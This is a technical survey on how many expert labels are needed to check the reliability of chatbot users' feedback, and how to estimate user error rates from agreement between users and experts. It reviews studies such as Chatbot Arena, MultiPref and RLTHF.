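Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, so dividing the set into strata uses up the budget quickly. With four signals and five topics, 600 items leave 30 for each of the 20 combinations, and each agreement rate has a margin of more than 15 points. The margin on a difference between two combinations is about 22 points, so the team could mistake chance variation for a sign that users are unreliable on a topic. A hundred items for every combination would take 2,000 judgements. It is usually better to choose the two or three distinctions that would change what the team does with the labels, and give each enough items.

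Checking 100 items can catch large problems. If the user and expert labels agree on 75, the true agreement rate is probably between 66% and 84%. That rules out user labels that are no better than coin tosses or that are nearly perfect, but it doesn't distinguish 70% agreement from 80%. A check of this size also can't rule out rare but serious errors. If 1% of user labels approve dangerous answers, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 100 will contain none of them. Finding none shows only that the true rate of such errors is probably below 3%.

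Published advice can underestimate how many expert labels are needed. Cai and Li estimate how attentive each user is from how often that user prefers the stronger of two models. Their method requires the rate at which attentive people would prefer it, which they suggest estimating from a few tens of expert-labelled samples. With 30 samples and an observed rate of 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 78%. This includes 50%, the rate at which attentive and careless users would look the same, so those samples cannot confirm that the method is usable.

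Close calls raise the number further when the aim is to judge the people who give the labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers a fraction $\eta$ of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response and $p_e$ the probability that the expert does. The chance that their labels agree is then

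$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

If the expert and a fully careful annotator each prefer a given answer with probability 0.9, they agree 82% of the time, while someone choosing at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. If both probabilities are 0.6, the careful annotator's agreement falls to 52%, and checking a few dozen items cannot distinguish the two people. For four public preference datasets, the researchers calculated the smallest error that any test could achieve, even with access to the true preference probabilities. On three of them, reaching a reasonable error level required inspecting between 100 and 500 items per annotator. Few chatbot users rate that many answers, so an expert set can measure the error rate of a signal or a topic but seldom that of an individual user.

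### Hiding the user's verdict

Experts should give their verdict before they see the user's thumb, vote or complaint, because people tend to favour an answer they have already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotations from community discussions with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers judged each quotation. When they saw no suggestions, their majority verdict included 40% of GPT-4's tags. When other workers saw those tags first, the figure rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

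The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false tags and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded the same tags against the assisted labels. The workers were no faster with suggestions but felt more confident. Experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a weaker hint than a list of tags. But even a modest pull towards the user's verdict would inflate the agreement with users that the expert set is meant to measure.

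Annotators can still be swayed by another judgment after committing to their own. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), annotators rated a chatbot's reply, then saw the problems GPT-4 had found in it and could revise their ratings. The revised ratings moved towards GPT-4's. So when experts judge an item again after reading the user's reaction, to find out why they and the user disagreed, the labelling tool should lock the first verdict and store the second separately.

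Siro and colleagues compared crowdworkers who saw the user's next message with others who did not. Those who saw it rated usefulness closer to the user's own rating, and they agreed more with each other when the request was vague. Only the verdict given without seeing that message should count towards the agreement rate. In a small pilot, workers who judged an exchange both with and without the message gave less varied reasons than workers who saw only one version, so a team that can afford it might give the second version to a different expert.

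### How much conversation to show

Experts need to see the conversation that came before the response. *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) had crowdworkers judge responses from 40 film conversations after seeing none, some or all of the preceding exchange. It measured agreement between workers with Cohen's kappa.

| Question | No earlier conversation | Part of it | All of it |
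|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response relevant? | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Is it useful to this user? | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Workers who saw no earlier conversation gave more favourable ratings, probably because they had no evidence against the response. An expert set labelled without that context would make thumbs-up ratings look more accurate than they are. When rating usefulness, workers also saw the user's next message, and agreement fell when they were given the whole conversation as well. The researchers think the extra material introduced ambiguity.

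These conversations had only 10 or 11 short messages, so showing everything was practical. For longer chats, experts could see only the user's opening request and the exchange. Workers in the study who saw these gave ratings about as consistent as those who read everything, with less effort. That worked partly because people looking for a film rarely change their minds about what they want. In a long coding session the request changes, and the expert will need the latest version.

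### Ties and items an expert cannot judge

An expert who has to choose between two equally good responses will pick one more or less at random. If a fifth of the pairs are equally good, the expert's choices on those pairs will match the user's vote half the time, which adds ten percentage points of disagreement even though nobody made an error. The form should allow a tie, and the team should report ties separately.

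Having no preference is different from being unable to judge. *TasteRoute* (2026), which collects preferences between generated videos, offers both options and asks people who cannot judge to give a reason: a playback problem, an unclear prompt, two unacceptable videos, or a difference that is not meaningful. The last reason is hard to distinguish from having no preference, so a team that reuses the form should leave that reason out.

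Experts also need a way to mark items outside their knowledge. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked their automatic judge by hand, the annotators marked 16 of 110 technical items as unfamiliar, and the researchers left these out of the agreement figure. That is reasonable for a quick check, but the excluded items are probably harder than the rest. In an expert set, the developer should pass such items to someone who knows the subject, because dropping them would make the user labels look more reliable than they are.

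### Second opinions and adjudication

At least some items need independent judgements from two experts, because the developer must know how often experts disagree before correcting for their errors. With a fixed number of judgements, judging some items twice means covering fewer items. For example, 600 judgements can cover 600 items once, with a margin of error of 3.5 points at 75% agreement, or 300 items twice, with a margin of 4.9 points. A sensible compromise is to have one expert judge 500 items and a second expert judge a random 100 of them, which keeps the margin at 3.8 points.

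Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, in which the same person labels some items twice without being told. A careful annotator should mostly repeat the first answer even on a matter of taste, so the check works where comparison with another person is not very informative. A developer can't ask users to rate an answer again a week later but can easily ask experts to. The check detects only carelessness, since an expert who misreads the policy will misread it the same way both times.

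When two experts disagree, a third can adjudicate after reading their reasons, also without seeing the user's signal. The adjudicator should be able to decide that an item has no target label, for example when the policy doesn't cover it. Some teams use a vote instead. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) had five crowdworkers compare each pair of responses, with ties allowed, and took the majority answer. With three possible answers, five people can split two, two and one, so the team has to decide beforehand how to handle such a split. The developer should keep the original labels, because the adjudicated ones don't show how much the experts disagreed.

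Reviewing only the items on which the expert and the user differ saves money, but it biases the result in the user's favour. Suppose that users are right 80% of the time and experts 90%, and that their errors are independent. They agree on 74% of items: 72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong. If reviewers judge the remaining 26% perfectly, they find that the user was right on a further 8% of all items, which raises measured user accuracy to 82%. This is too high because the shared errors are never reviewed and count as correct. Reviewing disagreements between experts, or a random sample of all items, does not favour the user in this way.

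### Holding part of the set back

Before anyone fits a correction, the developer should randomly set aside part of the expert set and not use it until the final check. A correction tuned to a set of labels also fits the chance variation in those labels. Suppose a team tries 20 correction rules on 100 items, and every rule actually produces labels that are 75% accurate. If chance affected each rule independently, the best would appear to be about 83% accurate. Chance affects rules tested on the same items in similar ways, so the real exaggeration would be smaller, but the team can measure it only with labels it hasn't used to tune or choose a rule.

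All items from one user should go into the same part. Otherwise, a rule fitted to one person's habits will score higher in the test because of them. The held-back part also needs to be drawn at random or with known selection probabilities. If it contains only doubtful items, its unweighted results do not apply to the whole log.

Splitting the expert set between fitting and testing can leave few labels in each part. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats user votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, as the truth and measures the errors of LLM judges against them. For each of three pairs of chatbots, it used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the other 90% for testing. Each pair had between 414 and 494 votes, so the error rates came from fewer than 50 labels. Having few labels for fitting also limits how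 complex a correction can be. With 600 expert labels, a developer might use 400 to fit and choose a correction and keep 200 for the test, which would then have a margin of error of 6 points at 75% agreement.

### How far a small budget can go

Several recent studies try to get more from each expert label by using cheap labels on the remaining items. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, assumes an LLM rating for every item and expert ratings for a sample with known selection probabilities. The estimate of the average expert rating is

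$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - m_i)\right]$$

where $m_i$ is the expert rating predicted from the cheap one, $Y_i$ is the actual expert rating, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if an expert judged the item and 0 otherwise. The cheap ratings supply a first guess for the whole log, and the weighted expert ratings correct it. Because the developer set the selection probabilities, the estimate remains valid even if the predictions are bad.

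The number of expert ratings saved depends on $R^2$, the share of the variation in expert ratings that the LLM or user ratings predict. Matching the precision of $n^*$ expert ratings used alone takes at least $n^*(1-R^2)$ expert ratings, however many LLM or user ratings there are. With an $R^2$ of 0.7 and 2,000 LLM ratings, 65 expert ratings give the same precision as 200 alone. User labels would help less. If good and bad labels are equally common and users agree with experts 75% of the time, the correlation is 0.5 and $R^2$ is 0.25, so matching the precision of 600 expert labels takes at least 450.

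Kim also calculated how much a developer gains by sending more items to experts where the cheap ratings are weak. In one example with two groups of 500 items, where $R^2$ is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, the best plan uses 94 expert ratings, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. For the same precision, a single sampling rate for both groups needs about 101 ratings, and a badly chosen plan needs 195. Across the cases Kim compared, varying the rate saved at most 12.9%, so a team that does not know where its labels are weak loses little by sampling evenly.

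*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well an LLM judge's scores correlate with human scores, using cheap labels from other LLMs to choose which examples people label. The method draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the judge correlates with the other LLMs on each. People then label only the subset where that correlation is closest to its value on the full dataset. Across 15 datasets and four measures of correlation, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer annotations for the same accuracy. However, the estimate is no longer unbiased, and the usual margins of error do not apply. That may be acceptable for a rough early check with a few dozen labels, but less so for a figure on which a whole training run depends.

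*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports the smallest number of labels. It uses labelled examples to correct the confidence of many LLM judges, then combines their verdicts. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer, this method reached a prediction loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while using only the five best judges took more than 300. A loss that low means the combined verdict was almost always right and almost certain. Judgements on which users and experts honestly differ can't be predicted that well, so it isn't safe to assume that 75 labels are enough for user feedback.

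Expert labels can also go directly into the training data. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have GPT-4o label every preference pair and train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label. The labels at the top are probably right. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly favours the other response, the method reverses the label without human review. People label the pairs ranked just above these. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the better-supported GPT-4o labels, and the cycle repeats.

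The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a chatbot with DPO on each version of the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those it gave before DPO. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained chatbot won.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
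|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels clearly beat the same number of random ones, but choosing the right pairs was not enough. In a test on HH-RLHF that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when the method did not repeat human labels or remove poorly supported ones.

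The budget is larger than it looks as a percentage, because 6% of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 labels and 7% of TL;DR is about 6,500. Xu and colleagues used the datasets' existing human labels instead of collecting new ones for the experiment. They trained a reward model on these labels, reversed those that differed from its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the result as the human judgement throughout. A method that relies on a reward model to find errors may do unusually well when another reward model has helped to define the errors.

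RLTHF is therefore good evidence for targeting when the aim is to correct training labels, but it doesn't show that a few hundred expert judgements are enough. Its targeted labels also can't be used to estimate the error rate, because most pairs had no chance of being shown to a person. A developer who can pay for 1,000 judgements could use 600 on randomly drawn items for measuring, fitting and testing, and the other 400 on the most doubtful items in the training data.

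## How often users and experts have agreed

Nearly all published comparisons of users with experts use votes between two answers. On a site such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots, and votes for one, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. Chatbot Arena calls each contest a battle.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known check of these votes against expert judgement. They gave two Berkeley graduate students 160 random battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students worked blind, looked up factual claims, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. When the opponent was Llama-2, users agreed with the two students 72.8% and 77.8% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 89.8% of the time. When it was GPT-3.5, users agreed with the students 73.8%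 and 83.1% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79.4% of the time.

The researchers attribute most of the students' disagreements to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the remaining gap, which they put at 5 to 10 points, to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors. But the gap differs greatly between the two opponents. Against Llama-2, users fell 12 to 17 points short of the students' agreement with each other. Against GPT-3.5, users agreed with one student more often than the other student did. Each rate has a margin of error of at least about 6 points, so the GPT-3.5 result doesn't show that users were as careful as the students.

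Later studies repeated the check on other tasks. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) had three PhD students judge 100 battles involving questions about images. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, used votes from WebDev Arena, where users compare web pages built by two chatbots. They removed unclear requests and pages that did not run, then had two experts try out the pages from 100 votes. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a site that runs the chatbots' code so that voters can see what it does, and compared votes from 470 sessions with experts' verdicts. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 53 recruited participants compare animations of moving dots representing a person walking or jumping, and two experts judged 150 of the battles.

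*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from researchers on answers about scientific literature. Three of the authors reviewed a sample of votes from the site's public users and classed each as reasonable, ambiguous or wrong. Surge AI, a company that sells expert annotation, says it analysed 500 votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, now called LMArena, and disagreed with 52% of them.

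| Study | Votes checked | Experts | Ties | Users with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 160 | 2 graduate students | Not stated | 72.8% to 83.1% | 79.4% and 89.8% |
| Chou and colleagues | 100 | 3 PhD students | Excluded | 72% | 77% |
| | | | Included | 56% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 2 expert annotators | Excluded | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| | | | Included | 53.0% | 65.0% |
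| Zhuo and colleagues | 470 | 2 experts | Voters could declare one | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 | 2 language-model researchers | Not stated | 84.3% to 88.7% | 94.9% and 96.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 133 | 3 authors, one per vote | No separate figure | 73.7% reasonable, 17.3% ambiguous, 9.0% wrong | 82%, on 400 other items |
| Surge AI | 500 | Not stated | Not stated | 48% | Not stated |

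How often users can be expected to agree with experts depends on how often experts agree with each other, which varies by task. Almost anyone can see whether a set of dots moves like a person, and experts agreed about that 95% of the time. Research ideas are much harder to compare. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts judged the same 3,888 head-to-head comparisons of ideas written by language models and agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. A user who agreed with an expert 57% of the time on that task would match the expert about as often as another expert would.

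On BigCodeArena, users matched the two experts 83.2% of the time on average, exactly as often as the experts matched each other. Some of the users were volunteers recruited for their programming skills, and everyone could run the code, so the result may not hold for ordinary users who only read it.

The SciArena figures come from a more lenient test, in which reviewers judged whether an existing vote was acceptable. In the other academic studies, experts chose a winner themselves. The SciArena figures also exclude another 17 votes because the reviewers did not know the subject. Users' accuracy in this review is 74%, or 91% if the ambiguous votes count as correct.

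The figures from before 2025 may not hold for current models. Chiang and colleagues tested votes on models now several generations old, and users may find it easier to spot a weak model's mistakes than a strong model's. The 2025 studies of code and web pages show no obvious decline in agreement, but they used different tasks and experts. Nobody seems to have repeated the same check on the same kind of prompt as the models improved.

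### How ties change the figures

Including ties lowered agreement between users and experts from 77.4% to 53.0% in the web-page study and from 72% to 56% in the image study. Both figures in each study come from the same votes, but if a user picks a winner and an expert calls the pair even, the lower figure counts this as a disagreement and the higher figure leaves it out.

The two rates also give a lower bound on how common ties were. Let $D$ be the share of items on which both the user and the expert picked a winner. In the web-page study, they picked the same winner on $0.774D$ of all items. This can't exceed the overall agreement of 0.53, so $D$ is at most 0.68, and at least 32% of the comparisons involved a tie from the user, the expert or both. The same calculation gives at least 22% for the image study.

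A developer who plans to train on every vote in which the user picked a winner needs to know how often the expert picked the same response, picked the other response or called the pair even on those votes. Neither rate quite measures this. The rate that excludes ties leaves out pairs that the expert would call even. The rate that includes ties covers those pairs, but it also covers votes in which the user declared a tie, which won't be in the training data.

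Checklists can help experts agree about ties. Li and colleagues wrote a checklist of pass-or-fail tests for each of 50 requests, such as whether a button on the page works. With ties included, two annotators who used the checklists agreed 92.0% of the time, compared with 65.0% for experts without them. Much of the disagreement without checklists probably came from different ideas of how much better one page has to be to win rather than tie.

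The choice of rule matters even more when a study combines several people's labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 response pairs. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so about half of the combined expert labels depended on the rule for settling splits. When every split counted as a tie, crowdworkers and experts picked opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. When a split went to the first response if either person had chosen it, they picked opposite winners on 29.8%.

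To avoid choosing a rule, Jha also analyzed just the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and on the remaining 14.4% one group picked a winner while the other called a tie. These pairs are easier than average, so Jha treats 9.2% as the minimum rate of opposite winners for the whole dataset.

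### Agreement beyond chance

High raw agreement can also come from a lopsided contest. In the Llama-2 battles, users preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time, and the student who agreed with them less often preferred it 89.4% of the time. If each had picked winners at random but at those rates, they would still have agreed on about three quarters of the battles:

$$0.812 \times 0.894 + 0.188 \times 0.106 \approx 0.746$$

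They agreed on 72.8% of the battles. A program that always picked GPT-4-Turbo as the winner would have matched the student on about 89%.

Chiang and colleagues do not report Cohen's kappa, but their win rates allow a rough estimate if ties made little difference. Kappa between users and students is about −0.07 and 0.18 in the Llama-2 battles, and 0.20 and 0.42 in the GPT-3.5 battles. The students' kappa with each other is about 0.51 in the first set and 0.16 in the second. The two models in each animation contest were closer in strength than those in these battles, so chance would produce less agreement. The same calculation gives kappas of 0.67 to 0.74 between the participants and the experts, and about 0.9 between the experts.

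Chatbot Arena's voters clearly recognised the stronger model overall, so they weren't choosing at random. But a user's vote for Llama-2's answer was a poor predictor of whether a student would prefer it too. This matters less for a leaderboard, which averages thousands of votes, than for training, which uses each vote as a label for a particular pair.

Matching leaderboards are weak evidence that individual labels are good. Chou and colleagues ranked image models once from users' votes and once from PhD students' labels on 516 battles. The rank correlation was 0.87, but users and experts agreed on only 56% of individual battles with ties included. Jha found that crowdworkers and experts ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, even though they picked opposite winners on at least one in eleven pairs. The matching order was also partly luck, because changing the group of annotators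 moved the models' win rates by about two points. Jha calculates that this would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time.

### Surge AI's 52%

If Surge AI's figure were typical, a vote would be about as informative as a coin toss. The company published the figure in an undated post arguing that LMArena rewards length, formatting and emojis over accuracy. The company says voters skim for two seconds, but gives no data on reading times.

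It describes two votes for answers that contained errors. In one, a user preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In the other, the winning answer misplaced a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. These examples show that such votes happen, but two selected cases can't show how often.

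Surge AI published no protocol. The post doesn't explain how the company selected the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges had seen the user's choice, how they handled ties, or how often they agreed with each other. The company sells expert labels, so it profits when developers distrust free votes. That conflict of interest is a good reason to ask for the protocol, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

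The way ties were counted could explain most of the difference between Surge AI's result and those of other studies. Surge AI agreed with 48% of the votes, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the sample was random. With ties included, users and experts agreed on 53% of the web-page votes and 56% of the image votes. Each of those figures comes from only 100 battles, so chance could account for the gaps of 5 and 8 points. If Surge AI's judges could answer "tie" or "both bad" and the company counted those answers as disagreement, its result would be roughly in line with the other two. It would also be weaker evidence about users than the post suggests, because the experts in those two studies disagreed with each other on 35% and 41% of items when ties were included.

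If the company excluded ties, selection would have to account for much more of the disagreement. Suppose users and experts pick different winners in 23% of all decisive votes, roughly as in the web-page study. For that share to reach 52% in a sample, a disputed vote must be 3.6 times as likely to be included as an undisputed one. That could happen if the company looked for battles that a long, heavily formatted answer had won. It could also happen without any intent to find fault, for example if the analysts concentrated on close contests or on prompts with checkable facts.

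A stricter standard might add to either effect. The SciArena reviewers called only 9% of votes wrong, but could not call 26% clearly reasonable. The post doesn't show which explanation is right, so 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often users err.

### Paid annotators and researchers

Companies compared paid annotators with their own researchers before public voting sites existed. In an early OpenAI project on summarization, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that their annotators approved of summaries the researchers considered poor (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). In the follow-up, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their annotators more carefully and kept in close contact with them (*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, 2020). These annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73%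 of the time.

A later test at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, found 70% agreement on 209 items, or 77% without ties. With so few items, the margin of error on the 70% figure is about 6 points.

These rates fall within the range for volunteers on public sites, but a developer has more control over paid annotators. The improvement between the two OpenAI projects suggests that some disagreement came from annotators not knowing what the researchers wanted, which training can fix. Product users receive no training and usually don't learn what the developer means by a good answer.

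Agreement also depends on which experts are chosen. MT-Bench, the set of two-turn questions, includes votes by its own authors and by experts they recruited. On the 246 items where neither group was split, Jha found that the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. For crowdworkers and experts on MultiPref, the figures were 23.6% and 9.2%. Two groups that both count as experts can therefore differ about as much as crowdworkers and experts do, so an agreement rate means little unless the developer reports who the experts were.

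### Thumbs and other ratings of one response

There seems to be no published figure for how often experts would agree with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Liu and colleagues report kappas for written complaints, but these measure whether people recognise feedback, not whether an expert would agree with it.

The nearest thing to an expert check comes from *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which analysed complaints about an AI system that reviews research papers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read the papers and sorted all 283 review comments that users had downvoted by their likely fault. The researchers checked 26 of the comments themselves and agreed with the model on 23. One user had cast 41 of the downvotes on a single paper. Without that paper, the largest category was false positives (33.9%), which criticised something that was not really a problem. Other comments were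 trivial or asked for too much, and a few identified substantive problems.

If downvotes were used to label comments as incorrect, they would be right only about a third of the time by this count. They would be right more often as labels for comments that aren't useful, because a trivial comment can deserve a downvote even if it is correct. The researchers did not learn why users downvoted comments. To know how informative a downvote is, a developer would also need the share of false positives among comments that nobody downvoted.

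Ratings can also miss the quality that experts care about. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants rated how confident they felt about following each answer and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had labelled perfect and answers they had faulted. Participants agreed poorly among themselves, with an intraclass correlation below 0.4, so a real difference might have been hard to detect. Still, an easy-to-follow answer can leave out something important for the person's safety, and a reader who doesn't know about the omission can't mark the answer down for it.

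Medical studies have compared patients with doctors, but usually as groups. In *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer*, patients and specialists rated three sets of chatbot answers. The patients' median score for accuracy was 5 for every set, while the specialists' medians were 5, 4 and 4. The specialists were somewhat stricter, but medians don't show whether a patient and a specialist agreed about any particular answer. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions, but between pairs of experts. They found that specialists agreed on 87% of healthcare questions, more than in any of the other three fields they tested.

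A rheumatology project shows the danger of using a language model instead of doctors to grade a chatbot's answers. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, 84.1% of user reports called the chatbots' answers comprehensible, while an LLM grader rated only 21.9% of answers fully suitable for patients. Comprehensibility and suitability are different qualities, but the grader was also much harsher than the two rheumatologists who rated a sample of the same answers. They agreed closely with each other, and both gave the top rating far more often than the model did. A developer who had compared users only with the model would have concluded that users were far too generous.

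The bias was in the opposite direction on MultiPref, where all three LLM judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge with this bias would make user labels look better than they are.

The thumbs figures may be missing partly because ratings are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* examines a developer chatbot whose users rated only about 200 responses, or 0.6% of turns. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 turns to collect 600 rated responses for experts to judge. Even so, the developer would learn more about the product's own thumbs by having experts judge just those 200 responses than by borrowing an agreement rate from votes on a public site.

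## Estimating the flip rate from agreement

The share of items on which users and experts disagree equals the flip rate ε, the share of user labels that are wrong, only if the experts never make mistakes. If users and experts agree on 75% of items, some of the other 25% are the experts' errors, and both groups got some of the agreed items wrong. A developer who needs ε for a training loss has to allow for both kinds of error.

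### Correcting for one expert's errors

Suppose that every item has two possible labels, as when a user must choose between two responses. The user picks the wrong label with probability $u$ and the expert with probability $e$. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = (1-u)(1-e) + ue$$

Solving for the user's error rate gives

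$$u = \frac{1-e-A}{1-2e}$$

For preference pairs, $u$ is the average flip rate. At 75% agreement, it depends heavily on how good the expert is:

| Expert error rate | User error rate at 75% agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 18.8% |
| 15% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 0% |

An assumed expert error rate slightly above 25% would give a negative flip rate, which would mean that the assumed error rate is too high or the mistakes are not independent.

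We can't observe $e$ directly, but we can estimate it by having a second expert label the same items. If the two experts are equally accurate and make errors independently, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. If they agree 82% of the time, $e$ is 10%.

Both agreement rates come from samples, so both add uncertainty to $u$. Suppose one expert judges 500 items and agrees with users on 75%, and a second expert judges 100 of the same items and agrees with the first on 82%. The margin of error on the first rate is 3.8 points, and dividing by $1-2e$ raises it to 4.7. The uncertainty in $e$ widens the margin on $u$ to about 6 points, so the user error rate is probably between 13% and 25%.

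### Two experts of unequal accuracy

With a user and two experts, the developer no longer has to assume that the experts are equally accurate. The agreement formula can also be written as

$$2A-1 = (1-2u)(1-2e)$$

Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the user's agreement with each expert, and $A_{12}$ the experts' agreement with each other. Each rate gives an equation of this form. Multiplying the two equations that involve the user and dividing by the third cancels the experts' error rates:

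$$(1-2u)^2 = \frac{(2A_1-1)(2A_2-1)}{2A_{12}-1}$$

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive an equivalent formula for three classifiers in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. They assume that every classifier does better than chance, because the square root in the formula has two solutions and three classifiers that are usually wrong could produce the same agreement rates.

We can apply the formula to the agreement rates that Chiang and colleagues published for Chatbot Arena. For the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, $A_1$ is 73.8%, $A_2$ is 83.1% and $A_{12}$ is 79.4%. This gives $0.476 \times 0.662 / 0.588 = 0.536$. The square root is 0.732, so $u$ is 13.4%.

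| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Users' average disagreement with students | Estimated user error | 95% interval | Estimated student errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21.6% | 13.4% | 7% to 20% | 17.5% and 4.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.7% | 21.8% | 15% to 29% | 9.6% and 0.7% |

The correction is larger for GPT-3.5-Turbo because the students agreed with each other less often, so more of the disagreement with users could come from the students' errors. The intervals assume 160 battles per opponent and ignore ties. They are wide enough that the difference between 13% and 22% could be due to chance. A developer with the original labels can get such an interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing the same number of battles at random with replacement, recalculating $u$, repeating this a few thousand times, and taking the middle 95% of the results.

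The Llama-2 estimate fits the vote totals poorly. If users were wrong 22% of the time whichever model had given the better answer, GPT-4-Turbo could have won at most 78% of their votes, even if its answer was always better, but it won 81.2%. The gap is within sampling error, but users may also have erred more often when Llama-2's answer was better. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) extends the calculation to such uneven errors. It uses the frequency of each of the eight possible combinations of three votes, which narrows the answer to two solutions.

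When many people label each item, software can estimate everyone's error rates together. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this with an algorithm that infers the true preferences from the labels, uses those preferences to estimate each annotator's reliability, and repeats both steps. A product log usually has only one user vote per pair, so this approach is more useful for a panel of experts.

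### Mistakes that users and experts share

Platanios and colleagues warn that errors are not independent in most practical applications. Without that assumption, the agreement rate is

$$A = 1-u-e+2b$$

where $b$ is the share of items that both judges get wrong. Independence makes $b$ equal to $ue$. If users and experts both tend to prefer a long answer to a correct one, $b$ is larger, they agree more often, and the formula underestimates the user error rate.

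Mistakes that the experts share only with each other have the opposite effect. Two experts who misread the policy in the same way will often agree, so the formula overestimates their accuracy and counts too many of their disagreements with users as user errors.

Suppose the true error rates are 20% for users and 10% for each expert. If their mistakes were independent, a user and an expert would both be wrong on 2% of items, and the two experts would both be wrong on 1%. The table shows what happens when shared errors rise to 5% of items.

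| Who shares mistakes | User error from the three-judge formula |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.0% |
| The user with each expert | 12.5% |
| The two experts with each other | 23.2% |
| All three | 16.5% |

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. In a worked example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the older test detects 50% of cases and the new one detects 80%. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

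Judges can make the same mistakes without sharing a bias. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that severe disease is easier for every test to detect, so tests tend to miss the same mild cases. Similarly, users and experts may all notice a blatant error in a chatbot's answer but miss a subtle one. In simulations with five tests and 500 patients, assuming independence gave biased estimates when the tests' errors were correlated. Treating one imperfect test as perfect also caused substantial bias. Keddie and colleagues recommend a model that allows for correlated errors even when researchers are unsure whether any exist, because it reduces precision only slightly.

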